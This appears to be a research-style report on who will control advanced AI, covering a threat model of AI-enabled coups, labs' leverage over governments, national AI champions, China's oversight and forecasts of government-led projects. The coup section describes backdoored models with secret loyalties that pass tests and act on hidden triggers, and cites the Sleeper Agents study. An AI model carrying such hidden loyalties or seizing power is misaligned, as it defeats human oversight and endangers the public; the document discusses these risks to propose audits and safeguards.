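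The evidence therefore supports attempted capture and perhaps some weak capture, but not industry control of the government. Leading the Future wants a law overriding state rules, but Congress has not passed one. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the money AI groups spent on the elections came from the side that favors safeguards.

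The split between the labs offers less protection against capture where their interests coincide, because lawmakers are less likely to hear a well-funded opposing view. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about state laws, but both want electricity, chips and building permits. Both would also resist any order to give up their models without compensation.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, makes the most detailed case that AI could let a few people overpower a state. The argument begins with a current limit on would-be dictators, who need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit would not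 storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could replace the people who might refuse orders. An army of autonomous drones and robots would not need willing soldiers, and AI agents could do the work of officials who resigned in protest. If those systems obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need much human support.

Control of the best systems could also become very concentrated. A lab can run as many copies of a finished model as the available chips allow. If the model surpassed people at hacking, strategy and weapons design, the lab's leaders could use those copies like a huge expert staff to carry out a secret plan. Outsiders might not know what the model could do, since labs already keep stronger models than the ones they sell. The danger would grow if one lab pulled far ahead, because nobody else would have a comparable system to defend against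 it.

A lab's leaders might be able to capture the state without an army of their own, by training a model to serve them secretly and selling it to the military. The model would behave normally in tests and everyday use, but follow its hidden instructions when the time came. If the lab used the model to help train its successors, they could inherit the same loyalty. Eventually the government might rely on weapons and office systems that the same few people controlled.

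Researchers have shown that part of this is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior from the largest models. But the behavior was simple, and the researchers had trained it in deliberately. A loyalty that guided a model through a complicated plot and survived years of updates would be much harder to build.

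The plotters would also have to keep their secret inside a company with many employees, some of whom study models for this kind of behavior. They would need the military to give AI control over weapons before the military could reliably inspect the models. And they would have to trust the AI, because a system powerful enough to overthrow a government, and free enough from human supervision to do it secretly, might keep the power for itself.

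Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs to train their models to refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties and give several outside parties access to the models' abilities. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, as the Pentagon already does.

Presidents and generals, as well as lab executives, might use AGI to seize power. A head of government already commands an army and would only need AI to replace the people in it who might disobey. An alliance between a president and one lab might be the most dangerous arrangement, because the president could supply the army and the lab could supply the AI.

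### Are technology companies already sovereign?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consulting firm Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies already have a kind of sovereignty. Companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon make many of the rules online, much as states make the rules on their territory. His examples include their response to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without an order from any court or agency, Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump, who was still president, and Apple, Google and Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters.

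Later events weaken the example, because the companies settled with Trump, which a sovereign would not have needed to do. After he returned to office in 2025, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. X, formerly Twitter, agreed to pay about $10 million, and YouTube $24.5 million. They paid even though they had probably been within their rights, since the First Amendment generally lets private platforms decide whom to host.

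SpaceX offers a better example. In 2022, Elon Musk influenced a battle between two states by refusing to turn on the company's Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. He had this leverage because Ukraine had no similar service. He had far less leverage over his own government. When he and Trump quarreled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies.

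The labs' valuations can make them look like rivals to governments. In September 2026, Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Both figures exceed the Pentagon's annual budget.

But the Pentagon can spend its budget this year, while a valuation is an estimate of what a company's future profits are worth to investors. OpenAI had to ask investors for at least $30 billion in cash. Its value also depends on how the government treats it, because investors would pay much less for a lab that could not export its models, build data centers or enforce its contracts. A high valuation helps a lab hire researchers and buy chips, and it gives millions of shareholders a reason to object if officials treat the lab harshly. It also gives the lab a lot to lose in a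 fight with the state.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company shows how much state power a private company can gain. A royal charter in 1600 gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It raised its own troops, and in 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighboring provinces. By the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers, by some estimates twice as many as the British army.

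The company also sought influence over politicians at home. In 1695, Parliament discovered that the company had been paying large bribes and sent its former governor, Thomas Cooke, to the Tower of London. In the next century, many members of Parliament owned company stock, and employees who returned rich from India bought seats in the House of Commons. When Charles James Fox proposed in 1783 to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, its supporters campaigned against the bill. King George III had the House of Lords defeat it, then dismissed the government.

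Parliament regained control gradually, mostly when the company needed something. After a famine killed well over a million people in Bengal and a financial crisis struck London, the company asked for a loan in 1772. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, but also passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal and made the directors show ministers their correspondence. The India Act of 1784 went further by letting a government Board of Control read the company's dispatches to India and change its orders on war, diplomacy and taxes. The company kept its trade and its right to appoint most of its own officials.

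The company's charter also expired every 20 years, giving Parliament regular chances to set new terms. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its trading business in 1833. The company went on governing India for the state until 1858, when the Crown took over its territory and army after a major rebellion that broke out in 1857. Shareholders had long since lost any real control, but they kept receiving a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent until 1874.

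The East India Company's history gives some support to both sides. The company had its own army, great wealth and friends in Parliament, and it still lost to the state. But the India Act came 27 years after Plassey, the Crown took over 74 years after that, and the people of Bengal suffered greatly because of the delay. Parliament's best chance to take control came when the company ran out of money, which might never happen to a lab with AGI.

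Unlike American labs, the company also had the advantage of an army far from its government. The army was in India, several months from London by sail, so a governor could start a war before his superiors knew about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no armed forces, and their headquarters are in San Francisco, where American police could arrest their executives within hours.

### What the state still holds

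Governments control most of what a lab needs to operate. A data center needs land, permits and a connection to the grid. The largest ones use nearly as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, so a lab can't hide one or run it for long after officials cut the power. The most advanced chips come mainly from a few factories in Taiwan, and American export rules affect who can buy them. Courts can also freeze a lab's bank accounts and imprison its employees.

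Competition between the labs also helps the state, because it can replace one lab's model with another's, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Each lab also has experts who could help the government understand a competitor's model or detect an attack by it. In these respects, several private labs are safer for the state than a single dominant one.

These powers protect the public only if officials are willing to use them, and capture or dependence could make them hesitate. A government that ran its tax system, air defenses and benefit payments on one company's model could still cut off the lab's electricity, but it might do more damage to itself than to the lab. A lab that wanted to escape control would do better to become indispensable than to arm itself. Using several suppliers guards against such dependence as well as against secret loyalties.

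### Could a lab refuse a lawful order?

Apple came close to testing this in 2016. A judge ordered it to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused to write the necessary software and challenged the order in court. The FBI then found another company that could get into the phone and dropped the case. Apple never had to write the software, but no higher court had ruled that the order was lawful, and the FBI had an alternative.

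A harder case would be an order, upheld by the Supreme Court, to hand over the weights of the first AGI. If the lab still refused, judges could fine it daily and jail its executives for contempt. Federal marshals could enter its offices and data centers. To win, the lab would have to keep operating through all of this.

To defy the government, a lab would need engineers willing to risk prison, or AI that could do their work. It would need computing power that the government could not reach or did not dare to shut down. Banks, utilities and cloud companies would have to keep serving it, although they depend on the government too. No competitor could have a model good enough to take its place. The lab would also have to keep the police and military from intervening, by persuading them, disabling their systems or building a force that could resist them.

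No lab is known to meet these conditions today. Replacing engineers with AI looks the most achievable, because labs are already trying to automate their research. Keeping computing power safe looks much harder. A lab could move its data centers to a friendly country, but it would then depend on that country's government instead.

A lab could more easily deny the government a model than keep using the model itself. A few employees with the right access could delete the weights before marshals arrived to seize them. Those employees might go to prison, and the company would lose its most valuable asset, but the government would have to train a new model or take one from another lab.

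## How do other governments tie themselves to AI companies?

Most governments have no frontier lab to take over. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and the strongest labs outside the United States are Chinese. Other governments can buy AI from abroad or back a national champion, a company that a government supports with money, contracts or protection so that the country has its own supplier.

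### Why back a national champion?

One reason governments tie themselves to AI companies is the fear that a foreign government will cut off their access to AI models. The US order on Fable 5 applied to allies as well as rivals, so a bank in Toronto or a ministry in Paris that relied on the model would have lost it overnight, without any say. A Cairo Review contributor expects episodes like this to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because the US government can't withdraw them.

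Governments may also prefer local companies for reasons of law and language. American courts can order American companies to hand over data stored abroad. Toronto-based Cohere and Paris-based Mistral appeal to customers who don't want a supplier under American or Chinese jurisdiction, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). A local company may pay more attention to local needs. Germany's Aleph Alpha released its Kolibri model for public administration and industry, as dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported, and Saudi Arabia's Humain built its ALLaM model mainly for Arabic.

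A government could meet many of these needs by downloading a foreign open-weight model and running it on its own servers, which would keep the data in the country. But it would depend on a foreign developer for the next version, and it would need skilled people to adapt the current one. A national champion keeps those people at home, along with some of the jobs and profits.

### State ownership in the Gulf

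The United Arab Emirates has put its main AI company under the same leadership as its security services. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, which builds models and data centers. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024. G42's private shareholders include Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and received a board seat.

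Saudi Arabia's arrangement is similar. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025 and owns most of it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. In each country, a senior member of the ruling family can therefore decide which models the company trains, whether it releases them and who may use them. This is close to nationalization, except that the state created these companies rather than seizing them.

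The two countries have also bought shares in American labs. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026, shortly before SpaceX absorbed the lab. xAI was worth about $230 billion at the time, so the stake was a little over 1 percent. Stakes like these could give Gulf governments a share of the profit from AGI, as Bostrom's plan for worldwide ownership would, but they come with little or no control over it.

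The United States has considerable power over G42 and Humain because they need American chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of its deal with Microsoft. American officials can therefore influence whom G42 does business with, even though the US government owns no part of the company.

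G42 has relied on Chinese technology to develop AI models. G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi developed K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025. They started from one of the Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published.

The most capable AI in the Gulf will probably be American. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. OpenAI would keep the right to make decisions about any model it ran there. But in a crisis, the Emirati government could send police into the building. The United States could respond by cutting off new chips, but that would not recover any model weights already there.

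### State customers and investors in France and Canada

According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron has made Mistral a standard-bearer for French innovation. The French armed forces ministry is a customer, and an agreement announced in January 2026 lets the military use Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

Most of Mistral's money comes from private investors, many of them foreign. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The investors in that round therefore bought at most about 14 percent of the company between them. South Korea's Samsung led the round. France's state investment bank Bpifrance, the government of Luxembourg and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund took part, as did Nvidia and several American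 investment firms. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, probably has the largest industrial stake. It bought about 11 percent in 2025.

Mistral decides what to train and release. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so anyone, including the French government, can keep a copy. A government that wanted exclusive use of such a model would have to act before Mistral released it.

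Canada has gone further than France in buying shares directly. In October 2026, the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere, which sells AI to businesses and governments. This is probably the largest federal investment ever in the shares of one private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026). The investment is part of a funding round in which Cohere (2026) hopes to raise C$7 billion.

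The announcement did not state what percentage of Cohere Canada would own. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) gives a valuation of $36 billion, presumably in Canadian dollars, which would make the full investment worth about 4 percent. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (BetaKit, 2026) cites an earlier report that put the value at US$20 billion, or about C$27 billion, which would give Canada about 6 percent.

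The Canadian government will pay in stages and check Cohere's progress against a list of promises. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030 and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing there. It must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. None of these promises lets the government start or stop a training run, hold the model weights or approve a release. In November, investors were still asking what control the deal gave the government.

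Other governments seem to tie themselves to AI companies mainly to keep those companies in the country. In *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it was his job to give companies reasons not to leave. Some Canadian AI chip companies had recently moved to the United States or sold to foreign buyers. Britain's DeepMind was also sold abroad, to Google in 2014. The British government has since gained the power to block such sales on national security grounds, so a country can protect a company from a foreign buyer without owning any of it.

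Germany also has an interest in Cohere, which agreed in September 2026 to combine with Aleph Alpha. The new company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Schwarz Group, a German retailer and Aleph Alpha shareholder, pledged €500 million. When the two companies signed, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty".

The German government plans to buy a stake in Cohere for one euro, with special rights that resemble a golden share, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, a report from the news agency dpa. *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* (2026) reports that Germany is also considering a larger stake. A company with two home governments may be harder for either one to control, especially if they disagree about a military use or a foreign customer.

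Critics say Canada has the same conflict of interest that a US government stake in OpenAI would create. Lucy Hargreaves of the advocacy group Build Canada complained that Ottawa was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. The government doesn't seem deterred. In Nichols (2026), *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*, François-Philippe Champagne foresaw a larger role for the state in creating champions.

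Cohere and Mistral rely on American chips from Nvidia, which is a shareholder in both. In 2024 Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power at a Canadian data center that the American company CoreWeave would run. An American export ban would hurt Cohere and Mistral more slowly than it would hurt a customer of Anthropic, because they could keep using the models and chips they already had. But they would struggle to train competitive successors.

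### South Korea's contest

South Korea makes its AI companies compete for government support. In August 2025, the science ministry chose five teams to develop Korean models, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million). The teams would get chips, data and help with hiring. The ministry would test their models about every six months and drop the weakest teams, until two remained in 2027. It wanted models at least 95 percent as good as the world's leading ones.

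The government required each team to train its own model from scratch, but it did not ask for shares. In January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver, which runs the country's most popular search engine, because its model included an image-processing component that Alibaba had already trained for Qwen. It also eliminated the AI division of the game company NC for scoring too low. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage advanced, and the ministry later gave another startup, Motif, a place in the contest.

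The Korean government thus gained more influence over how its champions train their models than Canada is known to have bought with C$1.6 billion. But that influence lasts only as long as a company wants the prize, and Naver is large enough to carry on without it. The companies also keep their models and decide how to sell them, and the three that passed the first test published their weights.

South Korea's rule against reusing foreign weights did not cover chips. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and Korean companies. But Nvidia also depends on South Korea, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the advanced memory that its AI chips need. That memory probably gives South Korea more bargaining power over American AI than any of its own AI models do.

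### Europe's shared computers

The European Union is trying to help many companies at once. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, as many as the US Energy Department plans for its Solstice supercomputer. Companies and public bodies submitted 76 proposals from 16 countries.

Each gigafactory would be a partnership between governments and private companies. The EU would pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, the participating countries would at least match that, and private partners would pay for the rest. In return, governments would receive computing time that they could give to researchers, startups or their own agencies.

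A government that pays for a share of the computers gains no rights over a model that someone else trains on them. It could refuse computing time to a project it considered dangerous, but a large company could rent chips elsewhere. The gigafactories would also mainly use American chips, since no European company makes a competitive alternative. Europe's best counterweight is ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

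| Form of support | Public money or ownership | Who decides what to train and release | Foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership: G42, Humain | State funds own most of Humain and part of G42 | Chairmen from the ruling families | American chips under US license; K2 Think also used Chinese weights |
| State customers and investors: Mistral, Cohere | Small public stakes, including about 4 to 6 percent of Cohere for Canada | The company | American chips and some American shareholders |
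| Public contest: South Korea | About $390 million, with no shares | The company, but it must train from scratch to stay in the contest | American chips |
| Shared computing: EU gigafactories | €20 billion fund planned; EU pays up to 17 percent of equipment costs | Whoever uses the computers | Mainly American chips |

### How far behind are the champions?

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, combines the results of many tests into one index. When it introduced a new version in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with about 50 points, LG's K-EXAONE scored 32, and Mistral Large 3 scored about 23. LG's score was about 64 percent of GPT-5.2's, well short of the Korean government's 95 percent target, although an index score is only a rough measure of how good a model is.

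Mistral has since released newer models, but the leaders have improved too. In November 2026, the top three models on the index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

A general index is less useful for judging ALLaM, which Humain built for Arabic, or Cohere, which concentrates on business software. A tax office may prefer a weaker model that it can run securely in its own building. But a model chosen for those reasons can't replace one that can hack as well as Mythos. Samuel Weinbach, an Aleph Alpha founder who will become Cohere's research chief, said the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Canadian government wrote more modestly that its money would allow Cohere to develop "far more advanced models".

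The gap in money is even larger. Cohere's funding target is about US$5 billion, while OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September. Cohere promised to spend C$1.7 billion (about US$1.3 billion) on computing by 2030. Even at the low end of Belfield's cost estimate, that would pay for only about an eighth of a 1-gigawatt cluster.

### What can weaker champions show about AGI?

These cases are some evidence that governments don't naturally want to own every AI company that matters to them. France, Canada and South Korea all call AI vital to their sovereignty, but none has taken over its national AI champion. They asked instead for jobs, local headquarters, domestic training and reliable service. The Gulf states do own their champions, but they also own most of their other large companies, from oil to airlines.

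Aschenbrenner's reasons for expecting a government takeover do not apply to a company like Mistral. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a spy has little reason to steal them. The French government also has no reason to fear that Mistral's executives will gain power over the state. It worries that Mistral will fail or sell itself to Americans, so it treats the company generously.

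France might behave very differently if Mistral built something close to AGI. It has a long history of state ownership, and it fully renationalized its electricity company in 2023. Canada's 4 to 6 percent stake in Cohere is equally weak evidence of what Ottawa would do with a model that could break into foreign military networks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the Fable 5 order are more useful evidence of how states and labs might deal with each other near AGI, because in both cases the government was dealing with a frontier model.

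The national champions are more informative about countries that do not build AGI first. Such a country could keep funding a company that had fallen too far behind to catch up, or become a customer and host for an American lab, as the Emirates are doing. It could also seek a share in an allied project like the one Belfield proposed. Its bargaining power would depend mostly on what the leading lab needed from it, so South Korea's memory chips, ASML's chipmaking machines and the Gulf's money and electricity would provide more leverage than a second-rate model.

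### China steers without owning

China has labs close enough to the frontier for its government to worry about both their power and their secrets. The government can coerce companies far more than Washington can, but it has not formally taken over its leading AI labs. An article in the Cairo Review calls its method "state steering". Beijing has less need to own the labs because officials can shape their behavior through data and security rules, government purchases, the allocation of computing power and the Communist Party's contacts with executives.

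Some of this steering is informal. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The government wanted them to use Chinese chips. Restricting which chips a company can buy affects what it can train, even if no official reviews its training runs.

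The Chinese state sometimes also takes a small stake in an AI company. In 2021, a company owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors.

Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check samples of their model's answers for political, commercial and other risks. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that the company has marked as unacceptable. It should also refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable questions, a limit meant to discourage models that refuse everything sensitive.

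China's filing system gives the state the power to approve public releases and a large say over terms of use, which is more than any American law gives Washington. The company still trains the model, holds the weights and keeps the profit. The rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, which is the same gap that the American release reviews have.

The Cairo Review article argues that Beijing holds back from owning AI labs because state control can hurt their performance. Chinese labs need talented engineers, commercial customers and enough freedom to try new designs. A nationalized lab might lose its best researchers and spend its time reporting to officials. Chinese policy documents on AI therefore discuss better pay, movement of staff between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms.

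The contributor also sees no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, but a US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. A lab can help its country's military without belonging to it, as OpenAI does in the US.

The contributor thinks Beijing would still consider taking over a lab if an indispensable lab resisted official guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if war threatened over Taiwan. Evidence that an American lab had crossed a dangerous threshold could have the same effect. Even then, the contributor expects officials to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and limits on the models' use overseas.

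China has since moved toward controlling its models abroad. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

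China's draft is almost the reverse of the American order on Fable 5, which restricted use of the model over the internet. The draft would give the Chinese state a say over who holds a copy of a restricted model, and could stop a company from installing one in a foreign data center. It does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so foreign customers could still ask the model questions.

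Export licensing would let Beijing control one kind of release without owning any shares in the lab. It would also weaken one of the main attractions of Chinese AI for middle powers. The Emirati developers of K2 Think can keep the Qwen weights they downloaded, but Alibaba might need the Chinese government's permission to publish a future Qwen model that fell under the controls.

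## How likely do forecasters think each outcome is?

Most predictions about who will control AGI don't include probabilities. The most careful attempt to estimate them is a workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney. It covers only the United States and gives separate probabilities for only some of the possible outcomes. Other estimates come from forecasting websites and betting markets, whose questions sound similar but differ in ways that change the answer.

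### How the workshop worked

Anderson-Samways and Delaney invited 26 people to a three-hour online meeting, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on American AI policy who between them had worked at the Defense Department, the CIA, an intelligence research agency, a national laboratory and two major AI companies.

The meeting followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Participants first wrote down their own estimates and reasons. They then read each other's pseudonymous answers, looked at data on past technologies and discussed their disagreements. Finally, they gave new estimates, which the organizers averaged. The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method, an older way of combining expert opinions, but it doesn't require consensus.

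The participants forecast who would control the first AIR-10, an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms go ten times faster. In principle, researchers could test for this by having some teams work for ten weeks without any AI built after 2022, while others worked for one week with the new system. The system would qualify if judges who didn't know which teams had used it found the results equally good. Aschenbrenner defined AGI similarly, as a system that could do a decade of human work on algorithms in less than a year.

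The organizers asked participants how likely it was that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AIR-10, assuming someone in the United States developed it by the end of 2035. They counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and received the finished model.

The average answer was 34 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the professional forecasters 28 percent. The groups were so small that one or two unusual answers could account for much of that difference.

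Participants were also very unsure of their own answers. The organizers asked them to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range they were 90 percent confident would contain that forecaster's answer. The average range was 11 to 61 percent. Discussion didn't narrow it, and most participants changed their answers little.

There is also little evidence on how well this kind of exercise predicts events many years away. Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies of the Delphi method's accuracy over such periods, and the IDEA protocol is too new to have a long record.

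### Five ways the government could lead

Participants divided the 34 percent among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | What it means | Probability | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Government coordinates two or more labs | 14 percent | Government would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work badly together |
| Single contractor | One private lab agrees to build the system for the government | 9 percent | Labs already want to build it and would welcome the money | Congress may be slow to provide the money |
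| Government laboratory | One government lab does the whole project | 4 percent | Government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Government labs are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalization | A private lab starts the project and a government lab finishes it | 4 percent | A sudden disaster could push officials to act | The public and lobbyists would probably object |
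| Legal compulsion | Government forces one private lab to build the system | 3 percent | Officials might need a quick response to a foreign rival's progress | Labs are trying to build it anyway |

The 4 percent for nationalization covers only a takeover during the project. If the government seized a lab before the project began, the lab would count as a government laboratory, and if it did so after training had finished, the project would not count as government-led. Two participants thought a takeover after training was more likely than one during development, since officials might not realize what a training run was about to produce. The chance that the government will own a leading lab by the time of AGI could therefore be well above 4 percent, but the workshop doesn't show by how much.

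Any government-led project with two or more labs counts as a consortium, whether the labs are public, private or a mixture, and two participants said this breadth was one reason for their higher estimates. Another pointed out that a consortium might need only coordination from the government, not a large appropriation from Congress. The companies' donations to the Genesis Mission give this argument some support, although the donors have not agreed to train a frontier model together.

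Participants also gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would have primary control of a government-led project. Policy experts put it at 53 percent and forecasters at 40 percent. Military control is plausible because national security would be the main reason to start such a project and the Pentagon has a large budget. But it could shut out the foreign researchers on whom the labs rely, and the Energy Department has more experience with large computers. Multiplying 46 percent by 34 percent gives roughly a 16 percent chance that a military or intelligence agency would control the first AIR-10 from training to use.

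### What past technologies suggest

Before making their final estimates, participants saw data on 35 American innovations from the past. For each one, Anderson-Samways and Delaney had judged whether the government led the project. They sorted the innovations into five groups, each of which resembles AGI in some way:

- historically significant AI systems, of which the government led 23 percent
- general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy (40 percent)
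- dual-use technologies, which have both helpful and harmful applications (57 percent)
- ambitious projects in science and engineering (63 percent)
- megaprojects that cost more than 0.1 percent of US GDP (78 percent)

An AIR-10 system would arguably belong in all five groups, and the data can't show which resemblance matters most. A forecaster who expects the next AI system to resemble earlier ones can start from 23 percent, while one who gives more weight to the cost can start from 78 percent.

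The organizers' statistical tool let participants choose how much weight to give each group. With equal weights, it produced an estimate of 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent. Even with equal weights, the estimate depends on which groups the organizers chose. They left out technologies developed wholly or partly abroad, including electricity, railways and the automobile. That makes sense in a study of the US government, but it removes some of the best-known technologies that private inventors and companies developed.

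The megaprojects deserve less weight now than they might have a few years ago, because data centers like SpaceX's Colossus 2 show that private companies can pay for projects on a scale that once usually required a government. Governments still have more money than any company, but that is a weaker reason than it was to expect them to lead very expensive projects.

Eight of the 11 participants said the historical data had made them raise their estimates, and those who named a group of historical cases mentioned megaprojects most often. Their average final estimate was still far below 59 percent. Many expected the government to leave AI to private companies, or to move too slowly to reach AGI first.

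One participant noted that none of the past projects was a nationalization. This suggests that such takeovers are rare, but it is weak evidence on whether 4 percent is too high. If nationalization happened in 4 percent of cases, a random list of 35 projects would still have about a one in four chance of containing none.

### What is in the other 66 percent?

The remaining 66 percent covers every outcome in which the US government doesn't lead the project. Labs might stay private under light or strict regulation. The government might own a minority stake, or buy access to the finished model like any other customer. A lab might also become powerful enough to ignore the government. Participants gave no separate estimates for these outcomes, so the workshop results don't show whether regulation is more likely than lab dominance.

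The 66 percent includes outcomes in which the government has some control over the labs. Senator Blackburn's draft law, for example, would let officials demand a model's weights but not decide when to train it, so a project under that law would still count toward the 66 percent.

Some of the cases in the 66 percent could lead to nationalization soon afterward. For example, a private company could build the first AIR-10 and lose control of its successor to the government a year later. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire an advanced system after a company had built it and officials had seen its strategic value. Several also expected officials to care more about later milestones, closer to superintelligence.

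### Metaculus and the betting markets

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has produced lower numbers than the workshop. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cited its estimate of a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI". By July 2025, the forecast for Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) had risen to 15 percent for a government and was 76 percent for a for-profit company. The figures for all the possible answers added up to 106 percent, so small changes in them mean little.

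Another Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), is about whether that group will be part of a government project. Users put the chance at 11 percent in October 2026, compared with 10 percent two years earlier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the Fable 5 order apparently made almost no difference to the forecast. But the number of forecasters grew only from 90 to 97, and some of the earlier ones may not have updated their answers.

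Different definitions could explain much of the gap between 11 and 34 percent. A private lab that built AGI under a government contract would count as government-led under the workshop's rules, but Metaculus users might consider it a for-profit company. If the workshop counted only government laboratories and nationalized labs, its figure would fall to 8 percent. The Metaculus question also covers the whole world and has no 2035 deadline, so the two numbers would differ somewhat even if everyone agreed about the United States.

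Metaculus users expect some kind of large public effort. The median answer to *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was November 2027 in October 2025. A year later it was February 2028, more than two years before the site's median date for AGI. This could be consistent with the 11 percent estimate if forecasters expect a public project to start too late to overtake the companies, or to fund the companies without absorbing them.

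Forecasts of a government takeover vary much more on Manifold, where people bet with play money. In November 2024, traders in *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 37 percent. That fell to 30 percent by April 2025 and 21 percent by February 2026. Control here means direct and dominant managerial authority, so a government contract or a small shareholding would not count. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, which uses the same definition, stood at 23 percent in April 2026, after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company.

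Another market on the same site moved in the opposite direction. The chance that a top American lab would be nationalized by 2030 was 42 percent in January 2025, according to a list on Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*. It rose to 65 percent by June 2026, when the government forced Fable 5 off the market, according to CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*. Only 39 people had made a forecast. A bet on any top lab should have a higher probability than a bet on OpenAI alone, but a gap this wide probably also reflects vague ideas of what counts as nationalization.

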